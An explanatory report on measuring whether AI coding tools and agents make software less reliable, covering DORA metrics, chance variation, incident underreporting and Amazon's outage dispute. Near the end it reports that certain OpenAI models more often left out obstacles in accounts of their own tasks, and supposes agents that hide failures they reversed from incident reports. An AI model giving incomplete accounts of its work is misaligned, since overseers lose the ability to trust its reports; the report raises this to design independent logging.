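# Detecting early whether AI adoption is making systems less reliable

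## What counts as a decline in reliability, and why it is hard to see early

Software reliability is the degree to which a live system keeps working for the people who depend on it. Organisations constantly change their live systems to add features or fix faults, and any change can break something. AI coding tools, which write code at a developer's request, and AI agents, which carry out whole programming tasks with little supervision, have sharply raised the number of changes. Spotify's developers more than doubled the number of changes they merge (accept into the shared codebase) each month, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), and the company reviewed its quality and reliability controls as a result. The increase was much larger at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In the interview *Anthropic Scion, Google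 Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins* (Coelho, 2026), Riggins, a technology journalist, quotes the company's own figures of about 2,500 merged changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September.

More changes bring more failures even if each change is as safe as before. A rising number of failures is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that anything has got worse. The people who must decide whether to slow an AI rollout would like an answer within weeks, but loosely defined terms and chance variation in the number of failures make that difficult.

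### What to count

An incident is an event in which a live system fails or degrades enough to need a response. A deployment is a single release of one or more changes to the live system, so deployments at Spotify did not necessarily double when merged changes did. Exposure is the number of opportunities for failure in a period, counted in deployments, changes or agent actions depending on the purpose.

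The change failure rate is the share of deployments that fail and need immediate intervention. Failure intensity is the number of failures per unit of time. Engineers use the rate to judge their release process, but users experience the intensity, and the two can move in opposite directions. For example, if a company deploys four times as often and halves its change failure rate, its release process has improved, but its users experience twice as many failures over the same period.

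The best-known definitions come from DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery. Nathen Harvey, who leads it, lists five metrics in *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*:

- Change lead time: how long a change takes from its entry into version control (the shared record of the code) to its deployment in production (the live system).
- Deployment frequency: the number of deployments in a period, or the time between them.
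- Failed deployment recovery time: how long the team needs to recover from a deployment that fails and requires immediate intervention.
- Change fail rate: the share of deployments that require immediate intervention, usually a rollback to the old version or a quick fix. This is the change failure rate under a slightly different name.
- Deployment rework rate: the share of deployments that are unplanned and happen because of an incident in production.

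DORA treats lead time, frequency and recovery time as measures of throughput, and the fail rate and rework rate as measures of instability. Harvey (2026) recounts in *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* that DORA added rework rate only in 2024, and that in 2023 the researchers narrowed the definition of recovery time. Until then, it had included both failures that began with a software change and failures from outside, such as a data centre outage. Anyone studying AI's effect on reliability needs the same separation, because a power cut at a data centre adds to the incident count whether or not AI wrote the code.

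Harvey also advises applying the metrics to one application or service at a time. If two services each have 100 deployments a week, and 1% of deployments fail in one and 5% in the other, their combined failure rate is 3%. If AI doubles the deployments of the riskier service alone, the combined rate rises to about 3.7%, although neither service's own rate has changed.

In *dora metrics*, the consultancy Thoughtworks regards a worsening rework rate as an early warning of the risks of unchecked AI-assisted development. The rate may well be worth watching, but a rework deployment by definition follows an incident, so the rate cannot give warning before incidents begin to rise.

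### Whether, when and why

Asking whether AI has made a company's systems less reliable means asking whether the failure rate has changed and, if so, when it changed and whether AI caused the change. A company can have a firm answer to one of these questions without knowing the answers to the others.

Suppose a company gives every developer an AI agent in March, moves its main database to a new supplier the same month, and then sees failures rise. Its incident counts may clearly establish that the rise began in March. But however long the company keeps counting, the counts can't show how much of the rise came from the agents and how much from the database, because both changes happened together. To separate the two effects, the company needs a comparison, such as a team that changed databases but kept working without agents. Dates can also rule out a cause, since agents introduced in March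 could not have started a rise that began in January.

The word "cause" is also ambiguous. AI may make each deployment riskier, or it may only increase the number of deployments. Users suffer more failures either way, but the remedies differ. Riskier deployments call for better review and testing of the AI's work. If only the number has increased, the company has to decide whether the extra output is worth the extra failures, or whether it can reduce the risk of each deployment below its old level.

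### Chance variation, and an example company

A hypothetical company makes 200 deployments a week for the 52 weeks before it adopts AI agents, and those deployments cause an average of 4 incidents a week. Each incident traces to a single deployment, so the change failure rate is 4/200, or 2%. Those 52 weeks are the company's baseline period, which it uses to estimate the expected rate and how much it normally varies. For now, we assume that the company records every incident, although real companies do not.

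An average of 4 does not mean 4 every week. With 200 deployments, each carrying a small and independent chance of failure, the weekly count follows a Poisson distribution very closely. If the mean is λ, the probability of exactly k incidents in a week is

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, so the standard deviation, the usual measure of typical spread, is the square root of the mean. For a mean of 4 it is 2.

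With an average of 4 incidents a week, the formula gives an 11% chance of 7 or more in any given week, so the company should expect about six such weeks a year even if nothing is wrong. A week with 7 incidents looks alarming because it is 75% above the average, but it is only one and a half standard deviations above it. The company should also expect about one week a year with no incidents, which managers may be tempted to credit to something they did the week before. Ten or more incidents in a week would be stronger evidence that the rate had risen, because at an unchanged rate that happens about once in 123 weeks.

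Two standard deviations of real data will often be wider than the Poisson figure because incidents cluster. One bad configuration can set off several, and teams ship less over holidays and more before a launch. Statisticians call the extra spread overdispersion. A company should expect at least as much variation as the Poisson figure.

Once the agents are in use, deployments double to 400 a week. The risk of each deployment stays at 2% in case A and rises to 3% in case B.

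| | Baseline | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployments per week | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| Change failure rate | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Mean incidents per week | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Standard deviation | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Range holding at least 95% of weeks | 1 to 8 | 3 to 14 | 6 to 19 |

Failure intensity rises in both cases, and a customer who sees twice as many failures in case A has good reason to call the service less reliable. The change failure rate rises only in case B. If "less reliable" means the company's changes have become riskier, case B is the one to detect, and dividing incidents by deployments distinguishes it from case A.

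Even after the division, one week of data is weak evidence of which case the company is in. Suppose the company has 10 incidents in its first week with agents. The chance of exactly 10 is 9.9% in case A and 10.5% in case B, so that count barely helps distinguish the two cases. In case A, about one week in nine has 12 or more incidents, the average for case B. In case B, about one week in six has 8 or fewer, which is average or better for case A.

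Waiting makes the two cases easier to tell apart. Over four weeks, case A produces 32 incidents on average and case B 48, with standard deviations of about 6 and 7, so the two ranges overlap much less. But by then the company in case B has suffered, on average, 16 more incidents than it would have at the old risk per deployment. Any detection method has to balance the extra incidents that come from waiting against the false alarms that come from acting early.

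A decline is harder to detect in reliable systems because they fail too rarely to provide much data. A small team with 10 deployments a week and the same 2% risk has one incident every five weeks on average. If its risk rises to 3%, it has one about every three weeks. That is proportionally the same increase as the example company's, but the team could easily miss it for a whole quarter.

### The DORA surveys

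Much of the worry that AI harms reliability goes back to DORA's annual survey. DORA first formally studied AI in 2024, according to the analyst firm RedMonk (2025). That year, its researchers estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 7.2% more delivery instability and 1.5% less throughput. The drop in throughput was more surprising because the tools were supposed to increase speed.

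DORA's next survey, run between 13 June and 21 July 2025, drew nearly 5,000 responses. *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (DORA, 2025) reversed the 2024 finding on throughput, which now rose with AI adoption. Instability still rose too. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, described better throughput, "but often at the cost of stability". The size of the effect can't be compared between the two years. Harvey told TechTarget, a trade publication, that the 2025 estimates are in standard deviations from the mean, whereas the 2024 figures are percentages.

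DORA scored AI adoption by combining respondents' answers about how much they had relied on AI at work over the last three months, how often they turned to it when they met a problem or task, and how much they trusted its output. Among people with similar traits, environments and processes, those with higher scores tended to report more instability in the software they worked on.

DORA's survey is cross-sectional, so it compares different people at one moment and does not follow the same teams from before adoption to after. DORA itself describes the survey as "a snapshot, not a video". Heavy AI use may have made deployments less stable. But teams with unstable systems may have turned to AI because they were overworked, or something the analysis did not capture, such as pressure from impatient management, may have increased both AI use and instability. The result pointed in the same direction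 two years running, which gives it some support, but repeating a cross-sectional survey does not rule out these other explanations.

The data are also self-reports. DORA's *Survey Questions* asks respondents to judge their own reliance on AI and the quality of the code they work on, without reference to any log. Such judgments can be badly wrong. DORA cites an experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, in which AI tools slowed developers down by 19% while the developers believed the tools had made them 20% more efficient. That experiment concerned speed, and people may not misjudge failures as badly, since an outage is harder to overlook than a slowdown. Still, 59% of respondents to the 2025 survey thought AI had improved their code and only 10% thought it had made their code worse, even though higher adoption was associated with more instability.

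When METR attempted a newer measurement, many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and the researchers concluded that the data gave an unreliable signal (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, 2026). Anyone comparing AI users with non-users on reliability may face the same refusals.

DORA's 2024 estimate does not carry over directly to incidents, because the survey measures instability as a composite of answers. If it did, a 7.2% increase would raise case A's 8 incidents a week to about 8.6, against a weekly standard deviation of 2.8. Even a company that knew its old rate exactly would need nearly two years of weekly counts before the expected excess reached two standard deviations. An effect of that size could be real across thousands of firms and still be undetectable within almost any one of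 them. The increase in case B, where the risk per deployment rises by half, is far easier to detect.

DORA announced in early September that it would not run its survey or publish a *State of AI-assisted Software Development* report in 2026, though its research continues, according to *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (Circei, 2026). Circei heads Waydev, which sells engineering analytics and so stands to gain from the survey's absence, but Riggins confirmed the end of Google's annual survey in her interview with Coelho. In May 2026, DORA published a report on AI's return on investment. It describes a dip in productivity in the first one to three months of AI use, before output climbs, according to *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (DevOps Paradox, 2026).

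The 2025 figures are already partly dated because they mostly describe people working with chatbots and code completion, and companies now want to know about agents. In that survey, 61% of respondents had never used AI in agent mode, where it works in the background and may change code without direct oversight. Google Cloud, announcing the 2024 report, encouraged teams to replicate the findings in their own setting and use them as hypotheses for experiments, which is about the right weight to give them. Circei warns that a company that lets months of AI use go unmeasured permanently loses its pre-AI comparison data.

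### Outage surveys and clusters of outages

Some surveys ask only whether AI has caused an outage. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports one that the debugging company Undo ran in July and August 2026 among 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK firms. Of these, 81% said their organisation had experienced a production incident or outage linked to its AI coding tools in the previous six months.

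The 81% figure could hardly distinguish a safe tool from a dangerous one. If AI-linked incidents arrive at random and a firm averages λ of them in six months, its chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−λ). That chance reaches 81% when λ is about 1.7, or one incident every 16 weeks. Large firms deploy so often that they would exceed this rate even with very safe tools. Suppose that half of the example company's deployments contain AI-written code. In case A, where AI has added no risk per deployment, the company would still have about 100 AI-linked incidents in six months, so its leaders would answer yes, as they would in case B.

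A survey of whether firms have *ever* had such an outage is even worse. A firm that has answered yes can't truthfully answer no later, so among the same firms the share answering yes can rise but never fall, even if reliability improves. Neither version measures how many incidents a firm would have had without AI. The example company had about 100 incidents in every half-year of its baseline period, all from code that people wrote.

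Undo sells tools for the problem it surveyed. Its respondents all work on mission-critical software with complex codebases, so their answers may not apply to other firms. They also disagree with DORA's respondents about speed, with 79% saying their release cycles were no faster than before AI.

People can make a similar mistake when outages cluster. The Associated Press (November 2026) reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* that between 11 and 17 November 2026, failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault grounded flights across the United States. Many people wondered whether AI was involved. Officials and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked. According to Kitson (2026) in *AI speeds up the detection of software bugs*, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the incidents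 unrelated, and the head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, called JPMorgan's outage an "isolated incident".

Whether five prominent outages in a week are surprising depends on how many there usually are. If the average is one a week and outages are independent, a given calendar week has a 0.4% chance of five or more, and a year has about a 17% chance of containing at least one such week. If the average is two, about three weeks a year will have five or more. These chances are higher if someone notices the cluster first and then chooses the seven-day window to fit it. Without a count of outages in ordinary weeks, made by the same standard of prominence, nobody can tell whether the rate has changed or why.

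Some specialists do suspect an indirect link. AI has made security flaws easier to find, and companies rush out patches to close them, often without extensive testing. Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that month, almost 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to data Kitson cites from the security firm Qualys. If the specialists are right, AI would be adding deployments and making some of them riskier, a mixture of cases A and B, even at companies whose own developers had never used an AI coding tool.

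## Recording incidents and AI use, and estimating what goes unrecorded

The comparison between case A and case B relied on a complete list of incidents. Real companies miss some, and they often know even less about which of their changes AI helped to write. A gap in these records does limited harm if it stays steady, but much more if it grows or shrinks at about the time a company adopts AI, because the change in the gap then looks just like a change in reliability.

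### What to record

Many companies already keep an incident tracker, a database where staff report each incident. The tracker exists to help people fix the problem, so it may lack the information needed for a later analysis of AI. The table shows a more useful entry, using an invented incident at the example company.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Onset | Friday 13 March, 22:40 |
| Filed | Monday 16 March, 09:15 |
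| Severity | Level 2: more than 5% of payments failed for over 10 minutes |
| Triggering change | Deployment 4117, released Thursday 12 March |
| Author type | AI-assisted |
| Model version | Exact name and version of the model |
| Other AI involvement | None |
| Reporter | On-call engineer |

The onset is when the system began to fail. Trackers often sort incidents by filing date, which would move this one into the following week. The error can be much larger when a fault stays hidden. If a program starts corrupting customer records in January and nobody notices until March, counting by filing date would attribute the incident to the agents introduced in March.

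The company needs to define severity by measured effects and keep the same definition from the baseline period onward. People may apply a phrase such as "serious customer impact" differently over time. For example, a team that handles 12 incidents a week may stop filing small ones it would have filed when it handled 4. If the company has to change its definition, it can use the stored measurements to reclassify old incidents.

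Linking incidents to deployments lets the company separate failures that began with a change from those with outside causes, such as power cuts. The link also gives the release date, which matters because some deployments take weeks to fail, so the newest ones always look a little safer than they are.

Author type should have four values: human-written, AI-assisted, agent-authored and unknown. A change is AI-assisted if AI wrote some or all of it while a person directed the session. It is agent-authored if an agent produced it by itself, with people at most triggering and reviewing it. The "unknown" value is meant to keep people from recording a change as human-written merely because it has no AI label.

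An incident tracker holds only failures, so every week, including weeks without incidents, the company also has to save the number of deployments for each service, split by author type. It should also keep a dated list of other events, such as reorganisations, new suppliers and release freezes. People can rarely reconstruct this information accurately a year later.

### How AI use goes missing

The usual evidence of AI use is a label on a commit, which is a saved set of code changes. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, normally adds a line to the commit message naming Claude as co-author. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day*, from July 2026, describes in detail what such labels miss. Honeycomb sells software for monitoring live systems, and its engineers roughly doubled the number of changes they merge on their busiest weekdays.

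One of Honeycomb's heaviest users of Claude Code had no AI-labelled commits because the engineer's copy of the tool had the co-author line switched off. In 30 days this engineer ran 22 sessions and used 199 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Honeycomb found the missing labels only by comparing the commits with the tool's usage logs.

Labels can also be lost when developers merge a branch (a separate line of work on the code), because they often squash its commits into one, which can remove the co-author lines. Honeycomb recovered the labels of 245 merged changes from branches on its own machines and another 117 from GitHub's records of deleted branches. It then reclassified 112 changes by engineers who had no labelled commits but whose usage logs showed heavy use of Claude Code in the same month. Without these three corrections, it would have counted 474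 changes as made without AI.

Agent-authored changes should be easier to count, because the agent has its own account. Honeycomb counts its agent's changes by account name and considers that count exact. Counting by Claude co-author line would have missed 55 of the 96 changes (57%) that the agent had merged by 6 July.

Records can also overstate AI use. A commercial dashboard, set to accept weak evidence, showed that most of Honeycomb's changes involved AI before the company had made any of its own corrections. The share of AI also depends on what is counted. Honeycomb estimated that in April 2026 at least 95% of its engineers used AI, and that AI contributed to at least 63% of merged changes and 75% of new lines. The relevant share for a change failure rate is the share of deployments that involve AI, which may differ from all three.

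Missing labels can make AI-written code look safer, relative to human-written code, than it is. Suppose that in case B, half of the 400 weekly deployments contain AI-written code and fail 4% of the time, while the human-written half fails 2% of the time. The true ratio is 2. If half of the AI deployments lose their labels at random, the 100 that keep them still fail 4% of the time. But the unlabelled group now contains 200 human deployments with 4 incidents and 100 AI deployments with another 4, so its failure rate is 8/300, or about 2.7%, and the apparent ratio falls to 1.5. The ratio falls further if risky changes lose their labels more often, and it may rise if safe ones do.

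Researchers outside a company can't see its usage logs, so they have less to work with. For *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected about 302,600 AI-written commits from public code on GitHub. They included a commit only if its login, email address, author name or co-author line identified an AI tool. Depending on the assistant, 7.5% to 14.8% of these commits introduced at least one problem that automatic code checkers could detect. These figures describe labelled commits well enough, but comparing them with unlabelled commits from the same projects wouldn't reliably measure the effect of AI. The paper acknowledges that AI use may leave no reliable trace, so some unlabelled commits may also be AI-written.

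A company that improves its labelling should apply the new rules to its whole history. Between April and July, the number of surviving lines that Honeycomb attributed to people fell from 1,509,000 to 1,497,000, partly because it kept finding AI use in changes it had previously counted as human. If it had relabelled only recent changes, AI use would have appeared to rise faster than it did.

### When adoption began

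The day a company buys licences can be a poor start date for a before-and-after comparison, because many engineers may not start using the tool until months later. At Honeycomb, one or two engineers a month took up Claude Code from April 2025. AI's share of new lines reached about 18% in June, then fell to 8% by October because engineers who had tried the tool decided it was not yet worth the trouble. Seven more started in October, after the tool was improved, and eight in January 2026, after a new model was released.

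The largest change came later and involved few new users. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and within about a week Honeycomb's engineers were running far more sessions.

| 2026 | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers using Claude Code | 59 | 63 | 64 |
| Sessions per user | 21 | 35 | 70 |
| AI's share of new lines | 18% | 46% | 65% |

The number of users rose by 8% between January and March, but total sessions rose from about 1,240 to about 4,480. Honeycomb says this happened because engineers stopped supervising each step and began to delegate whole tasks. The company also reorganised its teams in January, so the new model may not have caused all of the increase.

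Suppose the risk per deployment at such a company rises from 2% to 3% in February 2026, when heavy use begins. An analyst who takes April 2025 as the start and looks at the following 12 months will average ten months at 2% with two months at 3%. If deployments are evenly spread, the average is about 2.2%, so the risk appears to have risen by one twelfth when it actually rose by half.

Agents came later still, and Honeycomb's own agent made its first commit to the main codebase on 23 April 2026. It had 3 changes merged in April, 13 in May and 70 in four weeks of June, when it accounted for 8.4% of all merges. A study of agent-authored changes at Honeycomb would therefore need a later start date than a study of AI assistance. The models also kept changing, with each new version of Opus replacing the previous one in most work within about a month.

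The company should record AI use every week: active users, sessions per user, the share of deployments from each author type, and the model versions. It can then define the start of adoption as, say, the first week in which at least a quarter of deployments contain AI-written code. The analyst should fix that threshold before looking at the incidents, because someone who sets it afterwards can easily choose the start date that makes AI look best or worst.

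### The recorded share

The recorded share is the fraction of real incidents that enter the record. On average,

recorded incidents = exposure × risk × recorded share

with exposure counted in deployments and risk taken per deployment. The example company's 4 incidents a week in the baseline period are 200 × 2% × 1, and its 12 in case B are 400 × 3% × 1.

If the company in case B goes from recording all its incidents to recording two thirds of them, it records only 8 a week. With 400 deployments a week, its measured change failure rate is 2%, the same as before the agents arrived. The company therefore appears to be in case A, even though its reliability has declined.

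The share of incidents that get reported might fall after an organization adopts AI. Engineers handling three times as many incidents have less time to report each one. An AI agent may also reverse a bad deployment within minutes, so nobody thinks the failure is worth reporting, even though customers noticed it.

Recording a low but steady share of incidents is less of a problem. If the company had always recorded two thirds of its incidents, it would have recorded about 2.7 a week in the baseline period and 8 in case B, the same threefold rise as in the full data. The smaller counts would vary more in proportion to their size, so the company would take longer to notice the rise.

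### What hospitals and drug regulators miss

Medical researchers have measured the underreporting of patient harm for decades. Usually, trained reviewers search patients' records for harm and then check how much of it staff had reported.

*Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents in an NHS hospital* (Sari and colleagues, 2007) compared a review of 1,006 admissions to a large English hospital with the hospital's own reporting system. The two methods together found 324 incidents: 270 from the review alone, 21 from staff reports alone and 33 from both. Staff had reported 54 of the 324, or 17%. The reporting system did worse on incidents that caused harm, picking up 6 of the 110 admissions in which a patient was harmed, or about 5%.

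American hospitals performed about as badly. For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general of the US health department asked hospitals whether their systems contained cases of harm that doctors had found in Medicare patients' records. Only 14% were there. Staff had often not regarded the event as something to report, so the problem was more how they defined a reportable event than how diligent they were.

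Classen and colleagues (2011) found an even lower share in a study of the Global Trigger Tool, a method in which reviewers look for clues in patient records, such as a dose of an antidote, and then investigate what happened. Reviewers using the tool found 354 harmful events in 795 patient records from three US hospitals, while the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems recorded 4.

Drug regulators rely on doctors to report suspected side effects. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that each compared such reports with a fuller count of side effects, for example from intensive monitoring of patients. Across the studies, a median of 94% of side effects went unreported. In general practice, the median was 95% for all side effects and 80% for the more serious ones.

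Software companies probably record a larger share of their incidents than hospitals do, because an outage often triggers an automatic alert, whereas a doctor may never learn that a drug caused a patient's rash. The hospital percentages therefore can't be applied to software companies. But the hospital studies do give reason to doubt that staff will reliably report serious cases. Each study measured the gap by comparing the reports with a separate source, and software companies could do the same.

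### Estimating the total from two sources

A software company can do the same with its rollback logs, which automatically record deployments that engineers or tools reversed. Suppose that over four weeks of case B, the example company finds 30 incidents in its tracker and 24 in its rollback logs, with 16 in both. That makes 30 + 24 − 16 = 38 different incidents, and some others will appear in neither source.

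The overlap makes it possible to estimate how many. Of the 24 incidents in the rollback logs, the tracker contains 16, or two thirds. If the tracker contains two thirds of all incidents as well, its 30 incidents are two thirds of the total, and the total is 45. In general,

estimated total = (number in source 1 × number in source 2) / number in both

which here is 30 × 24 / 16 = 45. About 7 incidents have therefore escaped both sources. Statisticians call this capture-recapture, because ecologists use it to count animals by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many marked ones they catch again. With numbers this small, the standard error is about 4 incidents, so the estimate is a rough one.

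The method assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that an incident in the rollback logs is as likely as any other to be in the tracker. Several things can make this assumption false.

- Severe incidents are more likely to appear in both sources. The overlap is then too large and the estimated total too low.
- The rollback tool may open a tracker report automatically. All 24 rollbacks would then be in the tracker, which would appear to be complete however many other incidents it lacked.
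- Engineers may skip the report when a quick rollback solves the problem. This makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high.

The company can reduce the effect of severity by estimating each severity level separately. Suppose the tracker has 16 severe incidents and the logs have 15, with 12 in both, for an estimated total of 20. That leaves 14 minor incidents in the tracker and 9 in the logs, with 4 in both, for an estimated total of 31.5. The two estimates add up to about 52 incidents, compared with 45 when the levels are combined. A third source, such as customer complaints, would let the company test for some kinds of dependence, though the test needs more incidents.

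Both sources must also cover the same period and use the same definition of an incident. Engineers sometimes roll back a deployment as a precaution, before anything has failed. If 4 of the 24 rollbacks were precautionary, the estimate would fall to 30 × 20 / 16, or about 38. Somebody has to read the entries and match them by hand, or at least check a sample.

At the English hospital, staff reported 54 incidents and the record review found 303, with 33 in both, so the formula gives an estimated total of about 496. If the two sources were independent, staff had reported only 11% of incidents, and the 17% above was too high because it left out incidents that both methods missed.

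To judge whether AI has made systems less reliable, the company should estimate the share of incidents that the tracker records both before and after adoption. Biases that stay the same will largely cancel in the comparison. If the estimated share was close to 100% before the agents and is two thirds now, the flat count in the tracker suggests that incidents have actually risen by about half.

### Reports that arrive late

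Some incidents are missing from the record only because nobody has filed them yet. This affects the most recent weeks, the ones that matter for early detection, and makes almost any chart of incidents seem to show a recent improvement.

Suppose that on the Monday after the example company's first week with agents, its tracker contains 7 incidents from that week. In the past, staff usually filed 70% of a week's incidents by the following Monday, so the expected total is 7 / 0.7 = 10. Epidemiologists call this correction nowcasting and use it to estimate current infections from the cases that laboratories have reported so far.

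The 70% comes from the onset and filing dates of earlier incidents, so the record needs both. The analyst should use only weeks old enough for nearly all reports to have arrived. Including recent weeks makes filing look faster than it is, because their slow reports haven't arrived yet.

The correction removes the bias but adds noise. If the true average is 10 incidents, the standard deviation is about 3.2 for the full count and about 3.8 for the corrected early count, which relies on fewer incidents. A company can get a more precise estimate by waiting another week.

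AI can also change the filing delay. Suppose agents now draft the reports, so staff file 90% of them by Monday. Ten real incidents would produce 9 early reports, which the old correction would turn into almost 13, more than the average for case B. If overworked engineers instead file only half by Monday, the same 10 incidents would produce 5 early reports and an estimate of about 7. It is therefore worth checking the filing delay every few weeks after adoption instead of relying on the baseline figure.

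### When better detection raises the count

A rising recorded share causes the opposite error. Suppose the example company recorded only two thirds of its incidents in the baseline period, or about 2.7 a week from 200 deployments. When it adopts coding agents, it also installs AI monitoring that catches every incident. In case A, where the risk per deployment has not changed, it now records 8 incidents a week from 400 deployments. Its apparent change failure rate rises by half, from 1.3% to 2%, entirely because of better detection. This apparent rise is as large as the real one in case B.

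Extra attention can have the same effect without any new tool. Weber (1984) noticed that British doctors' reports of side effects from new anti-inflammatory drugs rose for about two years after launch and then declined. But Hoffman and colleagues (2014) examined 62 drugs approved in the United States between 2006 and 2010 and found that most did not follow this pattern. Still, engineers who distrust a new agent may well report faults in its work that they would have quietly fixed in a colleague's.

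Better searching can greatly increase the number of known software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) reports that the total for 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the figure for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Flaws found in 2026 may have been in the code for years, so the count is weak evidence of whether programmers are writing worse code now.

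The share of these vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4% while the total has doubled, so the number exploited has doubled too. On these figures, attackers exploited roughly 1,400 of the flaws recorded in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 of those from 2025. If researchers had only found more harmless flaws, the exploited share would have fallen by about half. It may have held steady because publication draws attackers to flaws they would otherwise have missed, because AI helps attackers too, or because security firms have become better at noticing attacks. Better detection of flaws explains much of the rise in the number recorded, but it doesn't show that the danger stayed the same.

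A company can make a similar check by tracking incidents that it would almost certainly have noticed under the old system, such as a complete failure of its checkout page. If these severe incidents hold steady per deployment while minor ones rise, better detection is the likelier explanation. If both rise, the company has more reason to worry. It should track the number of severe incidents per deployment rather than their share of all incidents, for the reason the vulnerability figures illustrate. This check is slow because severe incidents are rare.

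### Amazon's dispute over AI-assisted changes

Even with a complete list of incidents, people may disagree about which ones involve AI. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in a week in early March 2026. In one, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours.

The company discussed the outages at a meeting of its retail technology staff on 10 March. The Financial Times obtained a briefing note for the meeting that described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among several factors. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), which republishes the newspaper's report, quotes the note's reference to "novel GenAI usage" without fully established safeguards. Roytburg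 writes that the newspaper later saw two versions of the note and found that someone had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

Amazon disputed the coverage in a statement on its website. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that its cloud business, AWS, was not affected. It denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who work with AI. It also said the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims.

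The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different periods. Amazon's statement covers a few outages in one week, while the note, as Roytburg describes it, covers a pattern going back to the third quarter of the previous year. It is quite possible that AI-assisted changes contributed to several incidents over those months and that only one of that week's outages involved an AI tool.

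Amazon's statement is harder to follow on the one incident that did involve AI. Amazon says the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems had let a user error spread too far. But it also says an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer might not have made the error without that advice, and the error would have done less damage if the safeguards had been stronger. Both contributed, so naming only one as the cause is a judgment call.

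In the record proposed above, this incident would have a human author or none, and the advice would be entered under "other AI involvement". For that week, an analyst would count no incidents with AI-written code and one with any AI involvement. Either count would be usable as long as the company applied the same rule every week. A single yes-or-no field for "caused by AI" would depend on who filled it in, and a company that sells AI tools and encourages its engineers to use them has an interest in the answer. Keeping every version of a report would also help, because a later reader could then see a deletion like the one the Financial Times described.

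Amazon had made a similar argument about an earlier interruption at AWS. Replying to press reports about the role of an AI tool, it blamed misconfigured access controls and said the same problem could occur with any developer tool, "AI-powered or not". That may be correct, but only a comparison of rates could show whether such mistakes are more frequent with AI tools.

Incident datasets also contain disputed claims. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026) is an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents. Its AI-written summary attributes the outages to inadequate review of AI-generated code and lists AWS among the affected services. Amazon denies both claims. Wharton's commentary *Governing AI Agents* treats the extra reviews by senior engineers as established fact, although Rogelberg's *‘Proceed with caution’* (2026) had already reported on 11 March that Amazon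 denied requiring them.

Amazon does seem to have tightened its rules. NDTV, citing internal documents obtained by Business Insider, reported a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, during which engineers must get two reviews and document their changes before deployment. A rule that covers all changes to critical systems is compatible with Amazon's denial that it made a special rule for AI. Anyone counting AI incidents from press reports would have to sort out such details for every case, and would still miss incidents at companies whose internal notes were never reported.

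### When agents write the reports

Companies increasingly have AI agents investigate failures and draft the reports. This could raise the share of failures that get recorded, since an agent can report a fault that a tired engineer would have ignored. But the record then depends on how fully and accurately agents report what they find, including failures in their own work.

In November 2026, OpenAI released the models GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. They performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays the same finding from the models' system card, OpenAI's report on its safety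 tests. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduced the omissions.

These tests looked at agents' accounts of their own tasks, which are somewhat different from incident reports. But an incomplete account can easily hide an incident, as when an agent deploys a change, sees it fail, reverses it and reports only that the task is complete. Suppose that in case B, agents handle half of the 12 weekly incidents and leave a third of those out of the record. The company would record 10 incidents a week and a change failure rate of 2.5%, and would miss half of the real increase.

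The finding also means that a new model can suddenly change the share of incidents that get recorded. If a company upgrades its agents and sees fewer incidents that week, the new model may be writing safer code or reporting a smaller share of incidents. Both changes would begin with the upgrade, so incident counts alone can't separate them. This is a good reason to record which model wrote each report as well as which model wrote the code.

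It is safest to take the essential fields from systems that the agents cannot edit. Monitoring software can supply the start time and the share of failed requests, and the deployment system can supply the triggering change and any rollback. The agent's report adds an explanation, but the incident is recorded even if the agent doesn't mention it. The company can also compare how much the agents' reports overlap with the automatic logs before and after each new model. If the agents mentioned 90% of logged failures under the old model and mention 70% under the new one, their reports have become less complete, regardless of any change in the code's reliability.

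## Separating more deployments from riskier deployments

Even a company with a good record of its incidents has to work out how much of any rise comes from shipping more changes. AI use and the number of changes usually grow together, so comparing incident counts before and after adoption can't show whether each change has become riskier.

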